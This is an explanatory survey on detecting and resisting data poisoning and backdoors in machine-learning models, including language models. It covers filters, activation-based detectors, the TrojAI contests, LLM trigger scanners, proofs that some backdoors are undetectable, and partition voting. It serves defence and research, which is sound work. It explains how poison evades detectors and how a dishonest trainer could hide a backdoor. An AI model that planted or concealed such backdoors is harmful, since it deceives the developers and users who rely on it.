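Each detector measures a property that poisoned data may or may not have, rather than malice itself. Duplicate removal detects repeated wording, so it misses reworded copies. Quality filters mostly measure form, so they miss code that is well formed but faulty.

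Outlier tests look for records that are unlike the rest. One common version measures perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a language model to predict. It should catch gibberish like the documents Souly and colleagues planted, but miss fluent false statements. It may also flag an untampered page of product codes.

In another version, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, compared how often each word occurred in suspect data and in a reference dataset, and flagged examples whose words were unusually common. They first tried this on a known backdoor dataset in which the poisoned examples contained an invented word. The test caught every poisoned example and wrongly flagged no clean ones. On a separate clean dataset, it wrongly flagged 3.6% of the examples.

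Counting words takes little compute and works very well against a trigger that hardly ever occurs in normal text. It fails when the poison consists of ordinary words. The researchers also tested it on another known attack, using a dataset about Israeli dishes, and it found none of the poisoned examples even though they had adjusted it to that attack.

### Language models as judges

A language model can classify text by its meaning, so it can catch poison that word counts miss. Draganov and colleagues tested GPT-5.1-mini as a filter. It read 1,000 examples, listed any suspicious themes, and removed every example that matched one. It was not told what the attack was, but it caught all the examples with the invented word. It also flagged 6.0% of the clean examples in that dataset, partly because some were harmful even without the trigger. It flagged 7.8% of the separate clean dataset, a rate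 that would mean 7.8 million false alarms in a corpus of 100 million documents.

When the researchers gave the judge an exact description of the attack, it became far more precise. It caught every poisoned example about Israeli dishes with no false positives, and every example in a dataset meant to give a model Hitler's personality, with a false-positive rate of 0.07%. In two further tests, a judge based on GPT-5 was given the key to a hidden code, which a real developer would not have. It picked out all 1,035 examples that carried the code and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones.

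A language model given a description of the attack can be almost perfect at spotting poisoned examples. Without that description, it will tend to look for offensive or dangerous content, so it may miss a paragraph that praises one company's software. Checking a large corpus with a language model is also expensive, but checking a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples would cost very little.

### Looking inside the model

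Other methods examine activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes each training example. Two examples with the same label may produce quite different activations. Researchers published two influential methods based on this idea in 2018. In one, activation clustering, the developer trains a model on the suspect data, then sorts all the examples with one label into two groups according to their activations. With the dogs and parrots, one group might contain real parrots and the other dogs with a yellow sticker.

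The other method, spectral signatures, gives each example *x* a score:

score(*x*) = (*v* · (*h*(*x*) − *μ*))²

Here *h*(*x*) is the example's list of activations, *μ* is the average list, and *v* is the direction in which the activations vary most. If poisoning has shifted the activations of the poisoned examples far in one direction, that direction will be *v*. The developer discards the examples with the highest scores.

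Both methods need the poison to be a noticeable share of the data. Suppose that clean examples have a variance of 1 in some direction, and that a fraction ε of the data is poisoned and lies δ standard deviations away from the rest. The total variance in that direction is

1 + ε(1 − ε)δ²

If 5% of the examples are poisoned and lie ten standard deviations from the clean ones, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to 5.75, which is large enough to stand out. With 250 poisoned documents out of 100 million at the same distance, it rises only to 1.00025. The method will then pick up some other direction, such as the difference between English and French, and the poisoned documents will get ordinary scores.

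The same problem affects *TCAP* (2026), a method for models that handle both pictures and text. It examines attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which pieces of the input influence one another. *TCAP* reports that only a few heads treat poisoned examples differently. Measurements from those heads should ideally form two peaks, one for clean examples and one for poisoned ones, but when poison is sparse the second peak is often too small to see. The method therefore fits several overlapping bell curves to these measurements and looks for a small group that might be the poison.

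Looking inside a model works much better when the researcher already knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into simpler features, and could tell prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Removing certain features also suppressed the switch, which could help a company repair a model after somebody has discovered the backdoor. But the researchers found these features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

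### Eleven defences against one attack

Draganov and colleagues then tested a new kind of poison, which they had developed from subliminal learning. It consisted of short, ordinary answers to everyday requests, such as converting a temperature, and the examples didn't openly mention the attack's subject. Models fine-tuned on them still came to express a liking for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, depending on the dataset.

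The researchers measured this by asking each model 50 versions of the request to name its favourite thing of some kind, and counting how often it named the target. Models trained on clean data hardly ever did. The results for GPT-4.1 Mini, after each defence had been applied to the data, were:

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a random 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
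| Word counts, attack unknown | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word counts, adjusted to the attack | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Judge, attack unknown | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Judge, told about the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Rewrite every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE, a later spectral method | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
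| Isolation forest, an outlier test | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Deleting a random 10%, one of the eleven defences, serves mainly as a baseline for the others. The word counts caught between 4.1% and 5.4% of the poisoned examples. The judge caught at most 1.2% when it didn't know about the attack and at most 5.8% when it did. These rates are no higher than the false-positive rates on clean data, so the detectors were in effect deleting examples for reasons unrelated to the poison.

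No defence consistently stopped the attack, as Draganov and colleagues conclude, but some did better than others. Rewriting every answer with another language model cut the attack's success by more than half for three of the four targets. These falls were between 34 and 54 points, whereas a difference of ten points could easily be chance with only 50 questions. Rewriting was less effective for the larger GPT-4.1, where 44% of answers still named Catholicism, compared with 64% at baseline. The classifier eliminated the liking for Stalin, but it had been trained on examples of the same poison.

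Some of the failures are also less surprising than they look. The judge model had already screened this data before the test, so the researchers were asking it to find what it had missed. They also applied activation clustering and the spectral methods to the output of a separate program that summarises sentences as numbers, rather than to the activations of a model trained on the poison. The original methods might have done better, though that isn't a safe assumption.

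The attack's more important weakness in practice is that its strength depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, and in the main tests every example was poisoned. Somebody who controls 250 documents out of 100 million could not use it. The poison that worked in such tiny amounts for Souly and colleagues was gibberish, which a perplexity test could catch. So far, the hardest poison to find has needed a large share of the data. A developer who downloads a whole fine-tuning set from one publisher is still exposed, because that publisher could poison as much of the set as the attack needs.

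It is also unclear whether people would do better than the programs. The researchers thought the examples looked harmless, but they didn't formally test human readers.

Questioning the finished models worked better than searching the data. The researchers asked the models directly about their preferences and had GPT-5 judge the answers. GPT-5 found something odd in 100% of the tests of the pro-Reagan models, compared with 30% for a clean model. Direct questions worked much less well on models that favored Catholicism only after a mention of Reagan. Petri, an automated auditing program, could hardly tell any of the poisoned models from the clean one.

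### The TrojAI programme

Many organisations never see the training data of the models they use, so they can only examine the finished model. TrojAI, a programme of the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), began testing ways to do this in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the programme's design and results, using "trojan" to mean a backdoor. The programme did little work on finding poisoned examples in training data, and the report calls it impractical for any single organisation to vet outside datasets and models fully.

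TrojAI worked as a series of contests. The organisers, who included NIST, prepared sets of models, some clean and some with backdoors. Research teams wrote programs to tell them apart, and the organisers ran these programs on hidden models. A public leaderboard showed the results, and teams outside the programme could take part. The first round, in June 2020, covered image classifiers. Later rounds covered models that judge the mood of a text, answer questions, detect objects, play simple games and recognise malicious PDF files. A round on large language models followed in April 2024.

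Two kinds of scanner emerged. Weight analysis looks for unusual patterns in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, and it works best on small models when the developer has other models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It takes far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it "arguably the most successful approach" in the contests, especially as the models got larger.

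The report's summary gives no single detection rate for the whole programme, and one would mean little, because methods that worked on images often failed on text and took a lot of work to adapt. The teams also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that nobody had planted. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may come to rely on the grass to recognise cows. An attacker can exploit a natural trojan just like a planted one, so a scanner that reports one has found a real fault, but not evidence of tampering. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model's other abilities remains an unsolved problem.

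Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models, for which they call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". A scanner can try to force each answer in turn from a classifier that sorts pictures into ten categories, but a language model can produce practically any text in response to practically any text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers.

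### Scanners for large language models

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found a way to avoid most of that search. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, they noticed that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples and repeat them when given almost no prompt. Their scanner collects 510 such outputs, looks for recurring phrases, and scores each phrase by how strongly it changes the model's internal behaviour. When a trigger is present, the model gives it unusually little attention while processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and it stops giving its usual answers. Finally, the scanner adds the ten highest-scoring phrases to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's answers change.

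The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence. It found 36 of them (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. The scanner did not always need to recover the exact trigger, because part of it was often enough to set off the backdoor. Two earlier scanners did worse on the same kind of models. BAIT found between 43% and 92% of the backdoors in three groups of models and did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth group. ICLScan found between none and two thirds, even when the researchers told it what the backdoor did.

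This is a success, and a flag from this scanner is much more useful than a flagged document because it comes with a suspected trigger, which the developer can try out in a few minutes. False alarms therefore waste little time. The test included only 13 clean models, too few to show how common false alarms are. None of the 13 was flagged, but the true rate could still be as high as 21% (0.79¹³ is about 5%).

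A clean result is harder to interpret, because the scanner may be unable to detect some kinds of backdoor. Suppose 1% of the models on a website have backdoors. If all the backdoors are of a kind that the scanner detects 88% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability that a model has one from 1% to about 0.12%. If half are of a kind that the scanner can't detect, the probability falls only to about 0.56%.

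Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that its scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, needs access to the model's files, and should be only one of several defences. The researchers planted the backdoors by fine-tuning, so the results may not carry over to poison in pre-training data. The last step of the scan needs a rule for what counts as a change. The researchers used one rule for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, and a backdoor that made a model slightly more favourable to one company might need a third.

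*Localize-and-Detect* (2026), by other researchers, tests a scanner that works in the same way. The scanner correctly identified the trigger in models that had an explicit one, but it flagged none of 18 models whose poison took effect whenever a user requested a certain kind of task, like the poems in the experiments by Sun and colleagues. These models scored no higher than eight clean ones because they had no explicit trigger, so most of what the scanner looks for was missing.

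A trigger may also be too vague to show up as a recurring phrase. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs from the model had anything to do with Harry Potter. The researchers' own method, which compared the model's activations with those of a second model, ranked that output second. The outputs ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers. The researchers didn't run Microsoft's complete scanner, and their outputs were only 30 tokens long, so the result is evidence against relying on memorised text alone, not against the complete scanner.

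### Searching for a known behaviour

A developer who doesn't know the trigger may still know which behaviour would be worst. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested how much this knowledge helps. They trained about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some obeyed harmful requests when the trigger was present, some labelled dangerous messages as safe, and others became hostile in general or towards one famous person.

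Their simplest method worked best. They added about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, to around 150 test prompts and recorded how often each token produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. Three more sophisticated methods, which adjust a prompt step by step to bring out the behaviour, never found the trigger.

But the researchers had put the real trigger on the list themselves. A developer could try every token in a model's vocabulary, but not every phrase, and a backdoor that responds to a topic or a person has no special word to find. Many other tokens produced the unwanted behaviour too. In one poisoned model meant to recognise dangerous messages, 97% of the random tokens made it classify them as safe. Like a natural trojan, this flaw is a good reason not to use the model, but it doesn't show that anybody planted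 a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues could rule out many of these tokens as the trigger by measuring how a token affects the link between the behaviour and the model's parameters.

They also found a partial exception to the rule that poisoning doesn't change benchmark scores. The poisoned models' average scores on four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points of those of clean models, but on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, some differed by up to ten points. The researchers suggest that developers could watch for this difference. However, they found it by comparing each poisoned model with one trained on the same data without the poison, and they argue that a developer usually has no such model. Most of their training sets were also 10% poison, far more than an outsider could normally add to a large corpus.

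Qin, Hua and colleagues also started from a known behaviour and tried to find the situation that triggers it. Their methods worked on simple backdoors made for the purpose but failed in more realistic cases.

Weight analysis has also made progress, at least on small models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that exposed every backdoor tested by comparing a model's parameters with those of clean models. At first, the method also flagged two of six clean models, because the researchers had trained those two at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Adjusting for the size of the changes removed both false alarms. But the gap between clean and backdoored models was narrower in other model families than in the one used to develop the method, and for one family the threshold depended on a single clean model.

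The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labels each file backdoored, suspicious or clean. It correctly identified four of five backdoored files, but labelled the fifth and all 17 clean files suspicious. A user could act on a "backdoored" verdict but could not tell from a "suspicious" one whether the file was clean. The researchers had refined the scanner's rules on these same files, so it may perform worse on new ones.

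### Conditions that make vetting worthwhile

The figures are very different for a small dataset. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, ten of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples were poisoned. Someone who read 100 of those examples at random would have a 65% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example, and reading 300 would raise the chance to 97%. A detector that catches 90% of poison with a 1% false-positive rate would flag nine poisoned examples and about ten clean ones, so nearly half of its warnings would be correct.

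Reading all 1,000 examples at a minute each takes 17 hours, which costs about $1,700 at $100 an hour. That is worth paying if the reader would recognise the poison at least a third of the time, using the earlier illustrative figures of a 0.1% chance of tampering and a $5 million loss. A detection rate that high is plausible for a strange word in capital letters, but not for the innocent-looking answers that Draganov and colleagues used.

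A trusted clean sample also helps, because most detectors need a reference for normal data or a normal model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* that defences applied after training typically need full access to the model and a small set of clean data. Someone who has only downloaded a finished model may have neither clean data nor a clean version of the model. A company that does its own fine-tuning is better off because it still has the model from before fine-tuning. It can also fine-tune a second copy on data it trusts and compare the two, although a backdoor from pre-training would be present in both.

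Known types of attack are the easiest to catch. Lists of known material made it possible to find the illegal images in LAION-5B and to filter out the Pravda network. Simple programs can also detect invented trigger words, gibberish and copied pages. These programs are worth running even if a careful attacker would get past them, because not every attacker is careful and the tools behind some of the known campaigns are public.

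Records of where the data came from can make a mediocre detector much more useful. Suppose all 250 poisoned documents in the corpus of 100 million come from one website that has no other pages. The detector with a 90% catch rate would flag 225 of them, but only two or three pages on an ordinary site of that size. A developer who counts the flagged pages by website will notice the poisoned site at once, without reading a million clean documents. Some clean sites will stand out too, for instance because they are written in a rare dialect, but a person can look at a few hundred websites. An attacker can avoid standing out by spreading the poison over 250 sites, which is more work unless the sites let anyone post comments.

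## What theory says about telling poisoned data from clean

Every detector in those tests missed some kinds of poison. Theorists have asked whether any detector could catch every kind, and what a developer can do if none can.

### Hats on cats

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no detector can tell poisoned data from clean using the data alone. In their example, they pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these pictures learned to associate hats with cats, so the hat became a trigger, and adding it to a picture of something else pushed them towards answering "cat".

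Now suppose that nobody tampered with the collection, but many owners had photographed their cats in hats. The pictures and labels could be identical to the attacker's, and a model would learn the same association. A detector that uses only the data must give the same result in both cases, so it either flags the owners' genuine photos or misses the attack.

Real datasets already contain such associations, like the natural trojans in the TrojAI contests. For instance, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet model label the picture "tennis ball". To tell an attack from an accident, a developer needs outside knowledge, such as how often people put hats on cats or who supplied the pictures.

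Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence depends on an assumption. Activation clustering and spectral signatures assume that poisoned examples look different inside the model. Some other defences assume that the trigger is small, which is false if the trigger is a hat. Others assume that poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones, which may be false for clean-label poison. An attacker who knows a defence's assumption can try to violate it.

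Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no detector can work against all attackers without any information about them, unless the data can take only a very small number of values. They add that detectors may still work in specific situations.

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) argues that an attack can't work without creating a statistical dependence between the poisoned data and the clean data, and it describes a detection method with a theoretical bound on its detection rate. This is compatible with the previous result, despite the apparent contradiction, because the proof relies on an assumption about the clean data. It assumes that clean data is exchangeable, meaning that the order of the examples carries no information.

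### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues built their own detector on the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let *g*(*k*) be a model's average output on pictures with a certain feature, after training on exactly *k* other pictures that have it. A higher output means that the model favours the given label more clearly. The strength of the feature is

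*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

or the effect of one more such picture. Another photograph of a rare dog breed helps a model a great deal with that breed, while another photograph with some grass in it changes little. A backdoor has no effect without poison and a large effect with all of it, so *g* must rise steeply somewhere in between. And if some natural feature were stronger, the researchers argue, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to flag the attacker's instead.

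They tested the detector on eight attacks that poisoned between 1.5% and 10% of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For each, they trained 100,000 small models on random subsets of the data to estimate how much each picture affected the models' answers. They then deleted the 10% of pictures with the highest scores (20% in one case) and trained a new model. In one attack, accuracy on pictures with the trigger rose from 19.9% to 85.1% after the deletion, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%.

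The assumption failed in one of the eight attacks, with 5% poison. Models trained on half the data had already learned the trigger so thoroughly that more poisoned pictures made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was almost zero. Training on 30% of the data instead solved the problem, but the researchers could diagnose it because they knew which pictures they had poisoned. The method also deletes a fixed share of the data even if all of it is clean. Nobody could afford to train 100,000 large language models to check one corpus.

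### Backdoors built by a dishonest trainer

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that it can use to change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves the loan. The bank tests the model on ordinary applications and finds nothing wrong.

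To define "undetectable", the researchers compare the firm's model with one from honest training. Let *A* be any program that examines a model and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every *A* that runs in a feasible time, the difference

|*P*(*A* outputs 1 for a backdoored model) − *P*(*A* outputs 1 for an honest model)|

is negligible. This means that it shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² or any other power of 1/*n* as the size of the problem, *n*, grows. A program that flags 3% of honest models would flag almost exactly 3% of backdoored ones.

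One of their constructions works against a bank that can only submit applications and read the answers. The firm adds a check to the model that reads certain details of the application as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the firm wants. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so nobody else can find even one application that the altered model treats differently from the original. The proof requires only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. However, someone who can read the model's code might notice the added check.

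Another construction works even if the bank has the training data and all the model's parameters. It applies to simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training doesn't change. The firm chooses these numbers so that they look random but contain a hidden pattern, which serves as the key. Finding the pattern would require solving certain lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. A version for a different simple network assumes that nobody can efficiently find a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph.

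The paper states that, under such assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". The theorems establish only that a dishonest trainer can build some undetectable backdoors, which doesn't prove that poisoned data can't be found. In the lattice construction, the firm trains on exactly the data it received and tampers only with the random numbers, which someone who posts web pages or publishes a dataset doesn't control. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that strategies based on data poisoning would "likely fail to be undetectable", because of defences such as spectral signatures.

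That remark is a guess, and spectral signatures miss sparse poison. But nobody seems to have proved the opposite. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), no earlier poisoning attack came with a formal guarantee of undetectability. The 2022 theorems therefore matter most to companies that hire someone else to train a model or download a finished one, and vetting the training data wouldn't protect those companies.

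*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) strengthens the result for a class of deep networks with a random first layer. The backdoored models are statistically so close to honestly trained ones that even a detector with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. With the key, the trainer can take any input and find a different one that produces almost the same output. Again, the trainer changes only how the first layer's random numbers are generated. The paper also reports that, in the 2022 lattice construction, someone without the key can produce misleading inputs more effectively than the trainer can with it.

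Users can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, do this for tasks in which the correct answers follow a known mathematical structure. As a simple example, if the correct answer is a linear function *f* of the input *x*, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*) for any *r*. A user can choose *r* at random, ask the model about *x* + *r* and *r* instead of *x*, and subtract the second answer from the first, so a trigger hidden in *x* never reaches the model. Tasks such as writing an essay or judging a loan application have no such structure.

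### Attackers who control only the data

Some backdoors respond to any input that fits a rule, such as being written in a certain style, so blocking known triggers doesn't stop them. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker cannot choose a rule that is as hard to work out as a cryptographic key if the rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples.

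The proof is that if training on labelled examples makes a model follow the rule, then the training procedure is a way to learn the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the model to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule depended on one secret position, but neither did better than chance when the rule depended on a random key that made it cryptographically hard to learn.

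But the defender needs inputs sorted into those that set off the backdoor and those that don't, and a developer who suspects nothing has no such collection. The theorem is therefore more useful after an incident than before one. Kaneko points out that it concerns reconstructing a rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs themselves to the secret rule.

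*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) finds that defence against an attacker who can choose the model's entire function is impossible if the model is complex enough to contain obfuscated programs, which are written so that nobody can work out what is hidden in them. Someone who only poisons data has less freedom because, as Kaneko notes, they never get to choose the function directly.

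### Voting instead of detecting

A developer who can't find all the poisoned data can still limit its influence. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Levine and Feizi split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each, and combine the models' predictions by vote. A hash of each example alone determines which part it goes into, so an attacker who adds an example can't change where the others go.

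Suppose that 70 of 100 models vote for one answer and 20 for the runner-up. Each added example goes into one model's part of the training data, so it can corrupt only that model. At worst, the model switches from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two votes. After 24 poisoned examples, the leading answer is still ahead by 46 to 44. With 25, the vote is tied at 45, and the result depends on the tie-breaking rule. The vote can therefore withstand about 25 additions, half the original gap. Altering an existing example can corrupt two models, because the new version may go into a different part, so the vote can withstand only 12 alterations.

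The developer doesn't need clean data to use this guarantee. If up to 24 of the examples are poisoned additions, removing them wouldn't change the answer, although the developer never learns whether any were poisoned. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee extends to backdoors if the trigger would not have worked without poisoned data. It doesn't cover a trigger, such as a tennis ball, that could mislead every voting model even if the training data were clean.

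The method costs accuracy because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi report these results for pictures:

| Dataset | Training pictures | Parts | Accuracy | Additions or deletions withstood for half the test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
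| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

For comparison, the single models that Khaddaj and colleagues trained on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary pictures, though they had a different design. Using more parts raises the highest possible guarantee, which is half the number of models. But it also makes each model worse, and on the harder datasets the models' votes were so divided that the actual guarantee shrank.

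The models can all learn from the same unlabelled pictures, but only if the attacker can change nothing except the labels. This version reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, and for half the test pictures it withstood 392 changed labels.

The main computational burden is running the models, because the developer has to run all 50 for every answer. Training the 50 models for CIFAR-10 took about 75 minutes in total on one graphics processor.

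Khaddaj and colleagues object that accurate models depend on many features that appear in only a few examples. If 30 documents mention a certain medicine and a developer splits the data into 100 parts and trains a model on each, at least 70 of the models will have no training data about it. Voting therefore offers little protection on rare topics, which are also the easiest to poison.

There may be no method much better than partition voting. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poison any learning method can withstand. If the conjecture is true, partition voting comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided the developer uses the most data-efficient learner.

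### Guarantees for language models

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in their experiment with 250 added documents. To guarantee an answer against that many, a developer would need about 500 models that all agreed. Dividing FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens among them would leave 30 billion each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, whereas the whole corpus would be enough for one with 750 billion.

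Generated text creates a further problem because a language model chooses each token based on the previous ones. If poison changes the third token, a guarantee for the fourth no longer holds. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) address this by having the models vote on one token at a time and giving the whole passage the weakest guarantee of any token in it.

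Voting has been applied to fine-tuning, where datasets are much smaller. In one test, 50,000 examples of software requests were split among 500 copies of a model with 1 billion parameters, which had to choose the right tool for each request. For the median request, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples to change the vote's result. The vote was correct 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. One answer took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds, though running all the copies in parallel would remove the delay.

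Guarantees for free text were much weaker. With 20 models trained on people's preferences between answers, the basic method could guarantee an average of only about six tokens against one changed example, and half a token or less against nine. Ghitu and Wicker could extend the guarantee to longer passages if it ruled out only a particular harmful sentence, but an attacker might be satisfied with a different one. The models that vote all start from the same pre-trained model, so a backdoor from pre-training would be present in every one.

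### Worst cases and ordinary attacks

Voting often works better than its proof guarantees. The proof assumes that one bad example can make a model give any answer, but when Souly and colleagues tested 100 poisoned documents, they failed to plant a backdoor. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than the guarantee for 20 models covers. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time on single models, but voting reduced this to less than 6% in every case.

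*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can backdoor some kinds of model. The paper doesn't examine whether an outlier filter would catch that example, and it describes provably undetectable poisoning as an open challenge.

A developer might instead want to calculate how many training labels an attacker would have to change to alter a particular answer. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* that finding the exact number is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, which are among the simplest models, so no known method is fast in every case. But many individual cases may be easy, and the researchers can calculate upper and lower bounds on the number.

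The impossibility results for detectors have the same limitation. They prove that any detector that makes no assumptions will miss some attack, but not that a typical attacker could find such an attack or would try to. An attack can also be hard to detect without a proof that it is, as the innocent-looking answers of Draganov and colleagues showed. None of these theorems establishes how much effort it takes to find a few hundred fluent false documents in a web corpus, or rules out doing it with little effort.
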